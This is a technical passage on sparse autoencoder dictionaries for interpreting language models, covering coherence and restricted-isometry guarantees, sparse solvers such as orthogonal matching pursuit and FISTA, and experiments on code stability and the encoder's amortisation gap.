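$$\|z - z'\| \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{\sqrt{1 - (2k-1)\mu}}.$$

The guarantee weakens as k grows, well before it disappears. With μ at the Welch minimum for the dictionary in the table, the codes can differ by up to 4ε when k is 20 and up to 16ε when k is 26.

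SAE reconstruction errors are large by this standard. The squared errors that Nelson and colleagues measured correspond to an ε of about 0.4 on activations of length one. Even for the ideal dictionary with k = 20, the bound would then allow a difference of 1.6. Two codes of length one with no active atoms in common are only 1.41 apart, so the bound would not rule out a complete change of support.

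Finding the right support is harder still, because it depends on the weakest active atom. Noise of length ε changes each dot product by at most ε, so orthogonal matching pursuit picks only correct atoms if

$$k < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right) - \frac{\varepsilon}{\mu\, |z_{\min}|},$$

where z_min is the smallest non-zero coefficient. Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov proved a condition of this form. Once ε reaches half the size of z_min, it no longer covers even one active atom. Forty equal and roughly perpendicular atoms that add up to an activation of length one have coefficients of about 0.16, well below an ε of 0.4. Treating the whole reconstruction error as noise is pessimistic, since some of it may come from features that the dictionary lacks, but the theorem has no way to separate the two.

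### What overlap does to an encoder

Overlap between atoms affects a single-pass encoder more directly than a sparse solver, which can remove one atom's contribution before looking for the next. Fumero (2026), in *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders*, derives an upper bound on the error in an SAE's code that depends on the dictionary's coherence and the code's sparsity. Fumero finds that the code can be wrong even when the dictionary is correct and the reconstruction is exact. The paper's lower bound concerns another source of error, unstable dynamics between the encoder and the decoder.

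The role of coherence is easy to see in the simplest encoder, which takes the dot product of x with each atom. The reading for an atom is its true coefficient plus the sum of the other coefficients, each multiplied by a cosine. The error is therefore at most μ₁(k) times the largest coefficient, and so at most kμ times it. Makhzani and Frey (2014), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, use this to prove that keeping the k largest readings gives the correct support if

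$$k\mu \le \frac{z_k}{2z_1},$$

where z₁ is the largest coefficient and z_k the smallest, all of them positive. The ratio on the right does not appear in the noiseless condition for orthogonal matching pursuit. With μ at the Welch minimum of 0.019, the encoder's guarantee covers 25 atoms of equal strength, but only 2 if the strongest is ten times the weakest.

These are worst cases, and the typical case can be far better. In the random dictionary with forty atoms active at equal strength, the bound allows an error of about five times the true coefficient, but an error that large would require all forty overlaps to have the same sign and be as large as the largest in the dictionary. The overlaps have random signs and a typical size of 1/48, so they mostly cancel, and the typical error is about 13% of the coefficient. A rough Gaussian estimate suggests that keeping the forty largest readings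 would find the right support about 98% of the time, although the theorem covers only 3 active atoms for this encoder.

### A failed guarantee and a bad dictionary

A low μ is sufficient for recovery but not necessary. For example, a dictionary might have d atoms in d dimensions, all perpendicular except for one pair at a cosine of 0.9. The theorem guarantees recovery only for k = 1, but the atoms are linearly independent, so every activation has exactly one code, and orthogonal matching pursuit finds it for any k. The dictionary's only flaw is that noise along the difference between the two close atoms grows about threefold in the code.

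Makhzani and Frey reason in the reverse direction, arguing that because the encoder finds the right support once training has converged, the learned dictionary "must be sufficiently incoherent". Their theorem doesn't support this, because an encoder can succeed with a dictionary that fails the condition, as in the random example.

Mendoza-Smith's expander SAEs, whose atoms have only w non-zero entries each, show the same gap between guarantee and performance. A coherence argument guarantees that orthogonal matching pursuit recovers the correct codes if β²ε(2k + 1) is below 1, where β is the flatness factor from before and ε is now the share of positions that atoms can lose to collisions. With w = 7 and k = 64, the atoms active on a typical token already cover 36% fewer positions than they would without collisions, so ε is at least 0.36. Since β is at least 1, β²ε(2k + 1) is at least 46. Orthogonal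 matching pursuit still reduces the reconstruction error by 15 to 25% compared with the trained encoders across the settings tested. This is evidence that the condition is too strict to be informative, but it does not show that recovery succeeds, because incorrect codes can also reconstruct well.

Whether the guarantee fails can depend on the choice of coordinates. Multiplying both the activation and the dictionary by an invertible matrix P leaves the exact codes unchanged, because x = Dz holds exactly when Px = PDz does, but it can change the angles between atoms. Chen and Peng chose P to spread the dictionary more evenly over the space, which raised the limit on active atoms for their random dictionaries from about 4.65 to 6.4. The guarantee then covered six active atoms instead of four, even though the problem is the same when there is no noise.

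A finer test, described by Lu, applies to one support at a time. Approximate each inactive atom as closely as possible by a combination of the active ones, and add up the absolute values of the coefficients. If the total is below 1 for every inactive atom, both basis pursuit and orthogonal matching pursuit recover every code on that support. By a rough estimate, a typical support of thirty atoms passes this test in the random dictionary, where μ guarantees recovery only for supports of up to four.

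Adding a copy of one atom to the random dictionary raises its mutual coherence to 1 and lowers its spark to 2, so the theorem no longer covers any codes. Yet supports that include neither copy are unaffected, and if forty atoms are active at a time, all equally often, only about one activation in 200 involves either copy. Mutual coherence is the maximum of the atoms' closest cosines, so it would also be 1 if every atom had a duplicate, which would make every code ambiguous. The full distribution of those cosines distinguishes the two dictionaries.

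**Opposite atoms.** The atoms d and −d have an absolute cosine of 1, so μ counts them as duplicates. They are duplicates if coefficients can be negative, since 2 times d equals −2 times −d. But SAE codes usually have no negative coefficients, and Mendoza-Smith found none in the trained SAEs even though the version of TopK used there permits them. Without negative coefficients, the activation 2d has only one code with a single active atom. Other codes, such as 3 times d plus 1 times −d, use more atoms and have a larger sum of coefficients, so a solver that penalises either will reject them.

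An entire dictionary can work this way. The d coordinate directions and their opposites, for example, form a dictionary with n = 2d and μ = 1. A ReLU encoder with the atoms as its weights gives every activation its sparsest non-negative code in one pass. It cannot represent both members of an opposite pair being on at once, because they cancel, as in the earlier example of two features that share one number. For non-negative codes, it makes sense to report the largest positive and most negative cosines separately, because a strongly negative cosine is a problem only if the network turns both features on together.

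Suppose a network represents "dog" (the parent feature) along a direction p and adds a perpendicular direction c (the child feature) when the dog is a poodle. The faithful code for a poodle has two active atoms. *Broken Latents* describes how the pressure for sparsity can lead an SAE to merge them. Since the parent is on whenever the child is, an atom along (p + c)/√2 can represent both, and the "dog" atom then stays off for poodles. The merged atom has a cosine of 0.71 with p, so a high μ correctly indicates a fault here.

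But the network might represent poodles along a single direction 45 degrees from "dog", because the two concepts have much in common. The correct dictionary would then have the same pair of atoms, with a cosine of 0.71, and forcing them apart would make it worse.

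## Restricted isometry on combinations that occur

A cosine describes two atoms, but a code uses dozens at once, and small overlaps can add up or cancel depending on the group. Restricted isometry is a condition on whole groups. A dictionary satisfies it at order s with constant δ if

$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2 \le \|Dz\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\|z\|^2$$

for every code z with at most s non-zero entries. The smallest δ that works is called δₛ.

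Let D_S be the matrix whose columns are the atoms in a group S, and let G_S = D_SᵀD_S be the matrix of their dot products. The condition holds for S exactly when every eigenvalue of G_S lies between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. For two atoms with cosine similarity c, the eigenvalues are 1 + c and 1 − c. If c is 0.9, subtracting one atom from the other gives a vector with a tenth of the squared length it would have if the atoms were perpendicular.

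### Why the order is 2k

As in the argument for spark, the difference between two k-sparse codes z and z′ has at most 2k non-zero entries, so

$$\|Dz - Dz'\|^2 \ge (1-\delta_{2k})\|z - z'\|^2.$$

If δ₂ₖ is below 1, different k-sparse codes give different activations. A spark above 2k ensures that too, but the restricted isometry inequality also limits how much two codes can differ when both reconstruct x approximately. If both are k-sparse and reconstruct x to within ε, they differ by at most 2ε/√(1 − δ₂ₖ). The coherence bound in the previous section is the same formula with (2k − 1)μ in place of δ₂ₖ, and δ₂ₖ never exceeds (2k − 1)μ.

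Order k would not be enough. In the earlier example of three atoms in a plane with d₂ = d₁ + d₃, every pair has an absolute cosine of ½, so δ₂ is only 0.5. Yet the codes (1, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1), which each have two active atoms, give the same activation. Testing pairs does not detect this collision because it involves all three atoms.

A smaller constant also makes the code findable. Basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse code exactly if δ₂ₖ is below 1/√2, or about 0.71.

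### Random dictionaries and real ones

Random dictionaries satisfy restricted isometry at order k with high probability once

$$d \ge C\,k \log(n/k),$$

where C depends on the δ required. Barg, Mazumdar and Wang (2015), in *Restricted isometry property of random subdictionaries*, note that no dictionary can do better than this rate, apart from the constant. The coherence guarantee needs d to grow with k², so for large codes the improvement is enormous.

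However, the constant matters at the size of real SAEs. With 4,096 atoms and groups of 80, k log(n/k) is about 315, well below the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M. But in a random dictionary of that size, the eigenvalues for a typical group of 80 range from about 0.46 to 1.75. δ₈₀ is therefore at least 0.75, which is above the threshold for basis pursuit with forty active atoms. A typical group would need about 850 dimensions to meet the threshold, and the worst group would need more.

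Certifying a particular trained dictionary is harder still. Brute force would require checking the same 10¹⁷⁰ groups of 80 atoms that made computing the spark infeasible, and no efficient general method exists unless P = NP. *Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property is Hard* (Bandeira, Dobriban and colleagues, 2012) proves that testing for a given order and constant is NP-hard. *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property, the Nullspace Property* (2012) shows that even deciding whether any constant below 1 works is intractable in general, because it amounts to finding a small linearly dependent group of atoms. *Approximately certifying the restricted isometry property is hard* (2017) extends the hardness result to approximate answers.

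These results concern worst-case matrices, so they do not rule out a fast certificate for some special design, but such designs have been hard to find. Barg and colleagues knew of only one explicit construction that got k beyond the order of √d, although random matrices almost always do. A single bad group refutes the property, so a researcher who samples a million groups without finding one has learned only about typical groups.

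### Typical supports

For many purposes, it might be enough for restricted isometry to hold on typical groups of atoms. Barg and colleagues study a statistical version, in which a group of k atoms drawn uniformly at random must satisfy the condition with high probability. For many standard families of matrices, d then needs to grow only in proportion to k, without the logarithm.

Their sufficient conditions use the mutual coherence μ, the dictionary's largest singular value, and the largest mean squared cosine between any one atom and the others. The requirement on μ is much weaker than before, since μ only has to stay below roughly a constant times (k log k)^(−1/4). A random group causes trouble when some atom is close to many of its members at once, and a few close pairs in the dictionary rarely produce that. The constants are again strict. For groups of 80 atoms in 768 dimensions, the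 theorem requires a quantity to be below 0.092δ, but that quantity is at least 0.21 for any dictionary, so the theorem covers none.

The larger difficulty for SAEs is the assumption that supports are chosen uniformly at random. *Submatrices with non-uniformly selected random supports and insights into sparse approximation* (2020) points out that all earlier results of this kind made this assumption, although in images the coarse wavelets appear in sparse codes far more often than the fine ones. The paper proves bounds for unequal frequencies and applies them to orthogonal matching pursuit and basis pursuit. In a language model, related features also occur together. "Poodle" comes with "dog", and legal language comes with formal language, so the supports that matter may overlap much more or much less than random ones.

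### The approximate version

Nelson and colleagues therefore replace the random model with the codes that the data produce. For two inputs drawn independently, let S be the union of the supports of their codes. Approximate restricted isometry, as they define it, requires the usual inequality to hold for every coefficient vector supported on S, for all such unions that occur. Like restricted isometry of order 2k, the condition covers the difference between two observed codes, since that difference is zero outside the union of their supports.

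Limiting the test to combinations that occur gives up protection against codes that never occur. In the earlier dictionary with four atoms in a plane, either e₁ and e₂ or p and q can reconstruct any point. An encoder that always uses e₁ and e₂ passes perfectly because those two atoms are perpendicular, even though p and q would reconstruct every input equally well.

The paper's main theorem closes this gap by also assuming that every atom is the only one shared by some two observed supports. In the example, e₁ would have to appear with two different partners, and the union of those two supports would contain three atoms in a plane and fail the test. If this assumption holds, the coefficients vary enough, and the reconstruction error is small enough, then two SAEs trained on the same data have nearly the same atoms and codes, up to order and sign. The differences shrink to zero as the error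 does.

For activations of length one and forty active atoms, the proof requires an error below 0.7% of the activation's length on every input, even with the most favourable values of its other constants. The theorem explains why conditioning should help, but the measured errors are around 40%, so it does not apply to any SAE in the paper.

Nelson and colleagues also repaired the proof after acceptance. While formalising it in Lean, they found that their assumption about varied coefficients was too weak, because it did not ensure this variety among inputs that share a support in the second SAE as well as the first. The revised assumption does ensure it, but the Lean proof takes that step as given, and the paper proves it separately.

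### Measuring the overlap in a group

To turn the condition into a number, Nelson and colleagues average how far the eigenvalues λᵢ of G_S are from 1:

$$R_S = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i}(\lambda_i - 1)^2.$$

The eigenvalues add up to the trace of G_S. Every atom has length one, so the trace is |S|. Expanding the square gives

$$R_S = \frac{1}{|S|}\left(\sum_i \lambda_i^2 - 2|S| + |S|\right) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(G_S^2)}{|S|} - 1.$$

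The trace of G_S² is the sum of all the squared entries of G_S. The diagonal entries contribute |S|, which cancels the 1, and what remains is

$$R_S = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\;\sum_{j \in S,\, j \ne i}\langle d_i, d_j\rangle^2.$$

R_S is therefore the sum of each atom's squared overlaps with the others in the group, averaged over the group's atoms. For two atoms with cosine c, it equals c². Calculating it doesn't require eigenvalues.

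R_S is 0 when the atoms in S are all perpendicular to each other. Two random directions in d dimensions have an expected squared cosine of 1/d, so a random dictionary has an expected R_S of (|S| − 1)/d. With 80 atoms in S and 768 dimensions, that is 79/768, or about 0.10.

Restricted isometry depends on the worst eigenvalue. A low R_S shows only that atoms overlap little on average, so it does not guarantee that codes are unique. For example, if 80 atoms are all perpendicular except for one pair of exact duplicates, each duplicate has a total squared overlap of 1 with the other atoms and the rest have none, so R_S is 2/80 = 0.025. That is a quarter of the random baseline, yet the smallest eigenvalue is 0 and any code that uses the duplicated atom is ambiguous.

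### Code stability in Pythia-160M

Nelson and colleagues trained several SAEs of each type from different random starting points, on activations from layer 12 of Pythia-160M. AbsTopK keeps the forty coefficients with the largest absolute values, so it can give an atom a negative coefficient, unlike ordinary TopK. The regularised version adds R_S to the training loss with a weight of 0.1. The last version also replaces the encoder with one that refines its code in five steps.

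To compare two runs, they pair the atoms as for the matched cosine and measure how much the supports overlap on the same input. The overlap is the number of atoms in both supports divided by the number in at least one. They calculate it once with each SAE's own encoder and once with orthogonal matching pursuit applied to each dictionary.

| SAE type | R_S | Overlap, solver | Overlap, encoder | Matched cosine |
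|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.183 | 0.350 | 0.398 | 0.813 |
| AbsTopK | 0.183 | 0.398 | 0.631 | 0.873 |
| AbsTopK, regularised | 0.114 | 0.472 | 0.526 | 0.858 |
| Regularised, five-step encoder | 0.132 | 0.343 | 0.375 | 0.797 |

R_S falls from 0.183 to 0.114, which is unsurprising because training penalised it. The change in the solver's supports is more informative. For a given input, the overlap between the two runs' supports rises from 0.398 to 0.472, or from roughly 23 shared atoms out of forty to 26, even though the atoms themselves become slightly less similar, with matched cosine falling from 0.873 to 0.858. Reconstruction error hardly changes, so better conditioning is the most plausible cause of the greater overlap.

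The comparison thus separates whether training finds the same atoms again, which matched cosine measures, from whether those atoms can be told apart in use, which R_S concerns. A single stability score would merge the two. AbsTopK has the same R_S as TopK but a higher matched cosine, and the solver's overlap is again higher for AbsTopK. The comparison between these two dictionaries is less clean because the solver can use negative coefficients, while the TopK dictionary was learned without them.

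Neither property is sufficient. The version with the five-step encoder has a much better R_S than plain AbsTopK, but it has the lowest matched cosine and solver overlap in the table. If two runs learn different atoms, their supports will not agree, however well conditioned the dictionaries are.

The overlap between the encoder's own supports, by contrast, falls from 0.631 to 0.526 with the regulariser, so users who rely on the encoder would see less stable features from the better-conditioned dictionary. On DINOv2, a vision model, the encoder's overlap instead rises from 0.524 to 0.585, while the solver's barely changes, from 0.374 to 0.386. Nelson and colleagues were also surprised that on real activations the encoder's supports overlap more across runs than the solver's do, because a well-conditioned dictionary should let the solver do at least as well. But higher overlap doesn't show that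 the encoder is more accurate, because two encoders of the same simple form can make the same mistake.

In their synthetic data, R_S was a poor indicator of correctness. When the true atoms were random directions, all four types scored between 0.098 and 0.106, close to the baseline. TopK had the lowest score but by far the worst dictionary, with a matched cosine of 0.606 between runs and a solver overlap of 0.172. The five-step version scored 0.102 and reached 0.999 and 0.997 on those two measures. So orthogonal matching pursuit can give almost perfectly repeatable codes at a size where even random atoms miss the 0.71 threshold.

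When the true atoms came in clusters, R_S was again a poor guide to stability. The five-step version had the highest R_S, 0.230, but also the most stable atoms and codes, with a solver overlap of 0.877. The regularised version with the ordinary encoder had the lowest R_S, 0.095, and a solver overlap of 0.706. The clustered atoms point in similar directions by construction, so a penalty that spreads them out to the level of random directions pushes the dictionary away from the truth. The regulariser still helped when the encoder stayed the same, raising the solver overlap from 0.675 to 0.706 and the matched cosine from 0.804 to 0.843.

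### Overlapping dictionaries, separated selections

If only the combinations that occur matter, a dictionary could contain many close pairs and still work well, as long as the encoder seldom selects both members of a pair. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) tests an SAE that behaves this way. Its encoder uses matching pursuit, which works like orthogonal matching pursuit but does not refit the earlier coefficients after each pick.

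Suppose the activation is exactly d₁ and the dictionary also contains a neighbour at a cosine of 0.9. A one-pass encoder computes dot products of 1 and 0.9, so TopK probably selects both. Matching pursuit selects d₁ and subtracts it, which leaves a residual of zero. If other atoms are also active, the neighbour can still be selected at a later step, but only through its component perpendicular to d₁, which has 44% of its length. Close atoms therefore do little harm in a matching-pursuit SAE, while training favours spreading them out in a one-pass SAE.

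The paper measures overlap with the Babel function, the largest total overlap between one atom and r others, both for the full dictionary and for only the atoms active together on an input. The SAEs were trained on activations from four vision models and had 25 times as many atoms as dimensions. Matching-pursuit SAEs had more overlap across the full dictionary than vanilla (ReLU) and TopK SAEs, but less among the atoms selected for each input. SAEs with a hundred active atoms per token showed the same pattern on a small language model trained on children's stories.

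A smaller experiment on handwritten digits complicates this contrast. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) again found that matching pursuit had the most overlap across its whole dictionary but the least among the features it selected together. Among the one-pass SAEs, however, the two measurements went together, with ReLU highest on both and TopK lowest on both. Overlap in the whole dictionary may therefore be a fair guide to overlap in use for a one-pass encoder. The two diverge when the encoder can take account of the features it has already selected.

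Theory shows that a coherent dictionary can still have well-conditioned supports. If every one of 4,096 atoms had a near-duplicate, a random group of 80 would contain both members of some pair more than half the time. Schnass (2026), in *Conditioning of incoherent sub-dictionaries sampled from a coherent dictionary*, studies random groups after rejecting any that contain a pair above a chosen cosine. The remaining groups are well conditioned with high probability up to a size of about d/log n, however close the rejected pairs are, as long as the dictionary as a whole is spread reasonably evenly over the space. The explicit constants are far too loose to give a guarantee for 80 atoms in 768 dimensions, and an encoder does not select atoms at random.

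### Who chooses the combinations

All these measurements need an encoder or a solver to supply the supports, so R_S depends on that reader as well as the dictionary. During training, an encoder can also lower the penalty by ranking different atoms highly, without any change to the dictionary. The solver overlaps in Pythia-160M are better evidence because calculating them does not involve the encoder.

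Using a solver for every dictionary makes comparisons fair but introduces its own bias. A solver that subtracts each selected atom's contribution before choosing the next will rarely select two near-duplicates for one input, so its supports look well separated even when the choice between the duplicates is arbitrary. The low Babel scores of matching-pursuit SAEs have this limitation because they describe the atoms within one code (order k), whereas uniqueness depends on pairs of codes (order 2k). If one input gets d₁ and a nearly identical input gets its near-duplicate, the feature is unstable even though each support is well separated.

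Nelson and colleagues' definition pools the supports of two inputs, which brings the duplicates together and exposes the problem. To save computation, though, they test the encoder's top 2k atoms on a single input. They argue that a nearly linear encoder will rank atoms close to the selected ones next, so the group should contain the most troublesome competitors. That seems reasonable for a one-pass encoder, but the group need not match any union of supports that occurs.

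Scoring groups of atoms drawn uniformly at random is a simple control that would show how much of a score comes from the reader. For random groups of s atoms, the expected R_S is s − 1 times the dictionary's mean squared coherence, which depends only on the atoms. By the Welch bound, this value is at least 0.084 for 4,096 atoms, 768 dimensions and groups of 80. If two dictionaries have the same random-group value but different scores on observed supports, the difference comes from which atoms occur together, and that may reflect the data, the reader or both. Running the same solver on both dictionaries holds the selection rule fixed, and pooling its supports across inputs keeps near-duplicates in the measurement.

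## Replacing the encoder with a sparse solver

A sparse solver can also replace a trained SAE's encoder entirely. If the codes then improve a great deal, the encoder was limiting the SAE. If they stay bad, the problem is more likely in the atoms.

### The frozen-dictionary test

The test has four steps:

1. Train an SAE as usual, then fix its dictionary D and offset b and discard the encoder.
2. Subtract b from each test activation and run a solver on the result, allowing as many active atoms as the encoder used.
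3. Reconstruct the activation from the solver's code with the same D and b.
4. Compare the result with the encoder's. On real activations, this means comparing reconstruction error, or how well the network predicts text from the reconstructions. On synthetic data, code correlation can also show how close each code comes to the true one.

The solver's reconstruction error is a score for the dictionary. Subtracting it from the encoder's error gives an estimate of the amortisation gap, but this difference doesn't measure the dictionary's quality. It may be small because the encoder is good, or because the atoms are so bad that no code would reconstruct the input well.

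Mendoza-Smith credits Google DeepMind's interpretability team with first applying a solver to frozen SAE dictionaries, in a 2024 progress update. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), members of that team, used the same test in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* to examine a new design, the gated SAE, whose encoder chooses the active atoms and estimates their coefficients separately. Gated SAEs reconstructed activations better than ordinary ones with the same number of active atoms, but the improvement could have come from the encoder or the dictionary. The researchers therefore replaced both types of encoder with the same solver. The gated dictionaries kept only a small lead, and the best dictionary of each type performed about equally well. The performance gap between encoder and solver was also smaller for the gated SAE, so much of its advantage seems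 to have come from the encoder.

They restricted the solver to non-negative coefficients because the SAEs' encoders cannot produce negative ones, and a solver that could use them would have an easier problem. Finding the best non-negative code is still NP-hard, and their dictionaries often had hundreds of thousands of atoms, so they used an approximate solver. They treated its result as a practical ceiling for any encoder, although a better solver might find a better code.

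Solvers are slower than encoders. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) timed both on activations from Pythia-160M with 12,288 atoms. A ReLU encoder took 0.14 microseconds per token and their solver took 8.22, nearly sixty times as long. The difference matters a lot when training on billions of tokens, but running the solver on 100,000 activations for a test would take only about a second.

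### Three solvers on one activation

Take two atoms with a cosine similarity of 0.6 and an activation that combines them:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \qquad d_2 = (0.6, 0.8), \qquad x = 2d_1 + d_2 = (2.6, 0.8).$$

The dot products of x with the atoms are 2.6 and 2.2. An encoder that uses the atoms as its weights returns these numbers instead of 2 and 1 because the atoms overlap.

Orthogonal matching pursuit starts with d₁, which has the larger dot product. The best coefficient for d₁ alone is 2.6, which leaves a remainder of (0, 0.8). The remainder has a dot product of 0.64 with d₂, so the algorithm adds d₂ and refits both coefficients by least squares. This means solving

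$$a + 0.6b = 2.6, \qquad 0.6a + b = 2.2,$$

which gives a = 2 and b = 1, the true code. Plain matching pursuit has no refitting step and would stop at (2.6, 0.64). Barin-Pacela and colleagues point to this distortion as a weakness of SAEs built on matching pursuit. The first atom chosen gets credit for what it shares with later ones, and the later coefficients come out too small.

Exact refitting requires solving a system of equations for every activation, which is awkward on hardware built for multiplying large matrices. Gradient pursuit, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues used, approximates this refit by moving the coefficients of the chosen atoms in the direction that reduces the error fastest. In the example, its first step after adding d₂ gives (2.6, 0.64), the same as plain matching pursuit. The next step gives (2.22, 0.64), and further steps approach (2, 1).

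FISTA adjusts all the coefficients at once. It minimises the squared error plus λ times the sum of the absolute coefficients, as in classical sparse coding. Each step moves the code z along the gradient of the error, subtracts a small amount from every coefficient, and sets negative ones to zero:

$$z \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; z + \eta D^\top (x - Dz) - \eta\lambda\bigr).$$

The step size η is 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD, which is 1.6 here, so η is 0.625. With λ = 0.1 and a starting code of zero, the first step gives

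$$(0.625 \times 2.6 - 0.0625,\;\; 0.625 \times 2.2 - 0.0625) \approx (1.56, 1.31).$$

A one-pass ReLU encoder could do this calculation, since it takes a weighted sum for each atom, subtracts a constant and clips at zero. The encoder lacks the later steps, which compare the reconstruction Dz with x and correct both coefficients together. FISTA also carries part of each update into the next, which speeds up convergence.

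In this example, FISTA converges to about (1.94, 0.94). Both coefficients are too small, an effect called shrinkage, because the penalty favors a smaller sum even when that adds some error. Refitting the coefficients of the two chosen atoms without the penalty restores them to 2 and 1.

Matching pursuit can also choose the wrong atoms. Suppose the activation is e₁ + e₂, the sum of two perpendicular atoms in three dimensions, and a third atom has a cosine of 0.6 with each of them. The third atom's dot product with the activation is 1.2, against 1 for each correct atom, so orthogonal matching pursuit picks it first. If only two picks are allowed, the code can include just one of the correct atoms, and 22% of the activation's squared length remains unexplained. A third pick would complete the correct pair, and refitting would reduce the wrong atom's coefficient to zero.

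With λ = 0.1, FISTA assigns a coefficient of 0.86 to each of the two correct atoms and 0.07 to the wrong one. Keeping the two largest coefficients and refitting them recovers the code exactly. The dictionary contains both correct atoms, but its score for this activation would depend on which of the two solvers is used.

### The amortisation theorem

O'Neill and colleagues' theorem on one-pass encoders applies when there are more atoms than dimensions and any combination of up to K atoms can occur, with K at least 2. It assumes restricted isometry, so other methods can recover the codes that the encoder gets wrong.

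The proof applies to ReLU encoders and uses the matrix A = WD. The entry A_ij is what one unit of atom j adds to the encoder's sum for atom i.

Suppose first that only atom j is active, with a coefficient of 1. The encoder returns the right code only if its sum for atom j is 1 and all its other sums are zero or negative, so that ReLU outputs zero for them. Hence A_jj = 1 and A_ij ≤ 0 for every other atom i.

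Now suppose that atoms i and j are both active with coefficients of 1. The sum for atom i is A_ii + A_ij, or 1 + A_ij, and it must again equal 1, so A_ij is zero. The same holds for every pair, so A is the n-by-n identity matrix. As with the round-trip condition, the rank of WD is too low for that, so no such encoder exists.

In the earlier example of three atoms 120 degrees apart in a plane, a ReLU encoder recovers any single active atom exactly. If the first two atoms are both active with coefficients of 1, the readings before ReLU are ½, ½ and −1, so the encoder finds the right atoms but halves their coefficients. Doubling the encoder's weights would fix this case, but it would double the coefficient when only one atom is active. A solver limited to non-negative coefficients can recover both codes.

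The algebra also applies to TopK encoders if the coefficients can vary. When atoms i and j are active with coefficients a and b, the encoder's sum for atom i is aA_ii + bA_ij. This sum equals a for all positive a and b only if A_ij is zero.

The theorem shows that the amortisation gap exists, but not how large it is. O'Neill and colleagues contrast it with earlier proofs that a ReLU encoder close to the true dictionary finds the right support with high probability when the codes are random. The results are compatible because the theorem requires exact coefficients for every possible sparse code. The theorem does not cover encoders with several layers or repeated passes.

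One experiment measured the gap by giving each method the true dictionary for sixteen-feature synthetic data. A standard encoder and larger encoders with an extra hidden layer learned to reconstruct activations through this fixed dictionary. The larger encoders reached a code correlation nearly 10% higher than the standard encoder did. A solver that started from the standard encoder's code and improved it by gradient descent did best, but its correlation was still only about 0.75.

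This probably understates what a solver can do, since O'Neill and colleagues say they did not use a more advanced one such as matching pursuit. But the true coefficients came from a normal distribution, so about half were negative. A ReLU encoder cannot output negative coefficients, while their solver's objective allows them, so part of the solver's lead may come from that restriction on the encoder.

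### Good and bad dictionaries

Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran a similar comparison at larger sizes, from 50 to 10,000 atoms. Ten atoms were active in each example, with coefficients between 0 and 1. Given the true dictionary, FISTA reached a code correlation of at least 0.95 at every size. It reached at least 0.83 on combinations of features withheld from the training data.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues then tried three ways of reading the dictionaries that SAEs had learned: the SAE's own encoder, FISTA starting from zero, and FISTA starting from the encoder's code. For most types of SAE, all three gave a correlation between about 0.15 and 0.4. The two versions of FISTA agreed after 100 steps, as expected when every local optimum is also a global one. They concluded that the dictionary was the bottleneck, because the problem was solvable with the true dictionary but FISTA still gave low correlations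 with the learned ones.

The learned atoms support this conclusion. With 5,000 atoms, the matched cosine between the learned and true dictionaries was only about 0.2 to 0.35. Almost all the atoms the encoders activated were also wrong. ReLU activated about 120 atoms per example instead of ten, and fewer than 1% of them were correct. TopK activated the right number, but only 3% were correct.

The paper gives conflicting accounts of the solver's effect, describing no meaningful improvement over the encoder in one part and a consistent improvement, largest on the withheld combinations, in another. The result also depends on the penalty. The main test used FISTA with a λ of 0.1, but with a λ of about 0.5 and 5,000 atoms, FISTA reached a correlation of roughly 0.4, compared with 0.25 for the encoder. Even that is far below what FISTA achieves with the true dictionary, so the dictionary remains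 the larger problem at this size.

The test by Choi and colleagues seems at first to show something different. Their synthetic activations had 768 dimensions and an average of 60 active atoms. They trained ReLU and TopK SAEs on a million examples, froze the dictionaries, and computed new codes with 50 steps of FISTA. The table gives their results when every atom was equally likely to be active. Variance explained is 1 for a perfect reconstruction.

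| SAE | Atoms | Matched cosine | Code correlation, encoder | Code correlation, solver | Variance explained, encoder | Variance explained, solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.833 | 0.975 | 0.659 | 0.885 |
| ReLU | 6,144 | 0.970 | 0.780 | 0.962 | 0.633 | 0.872 |
| ReLU | 9,216 | 0.777 | 0.555 | 0.672 | 0.434 | 0.585 |
| ReLU | 12,288 | 0.367 | 0.157 | 0.168 | 0.268 | 0.249 |
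| TopK | 3,072 | 0.982 | 0.862 | 0.947 | 0.812 | 0.920 |
| TopK | 6,144 | 0.810 | 0.611 | 0.669 | 0.646 | 0.699 |
| TopK | 9,216 | 0.227 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.403 | 0.427 |
| TopK | 12,288 | 0.181 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.400 | 0.423 |

The solver helps a lot when the dictionary is nearly right. In the first row, the encoder's code correlation is 0.167 below 1, and the solver removes 85% of that gap. It removes 83% of the gap in the second row, 26% in the third and about 1% in the fourth. For TopK, it removes 62% in the first row, 15% in the second and zero after that.

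A more accurate solver can't give the right code if the dictionary's atoms are far from the true feature directions. If the closest atom to a true feature direction has a cosine of c with it, the best coefficient for that atom leaves a share 1 − c² of the feature's squared length unexplained. This share is 3% at a cosine of 0.983 and 87% at 0.367. The solver can reduce the remaining error only by using other atoms, which are supposed to represent other features.

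The two papers agree once dictionary quality is taken into account. At 5,000 atoms, the SAEs of Barin-Pacela and colleagues had matched cosines in the range where Choi and colleagues also found almost no improvement. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also obtained a good dictionary with 100 atoms, where TopK reached a matched cosine of 0.93. At that size, FISTA with a TopK dictionary gave a code correlation of 0.87 on the withheld combinations before any further training of the atoms. In a separate experiment with 100 atoms, the TopK encoder's correlation levelled off between 0.35 and 0.45 on familiar combinations. The comparison is indirect, but it suggests a large amortisation gap for an accurate dictionary, as in the table.

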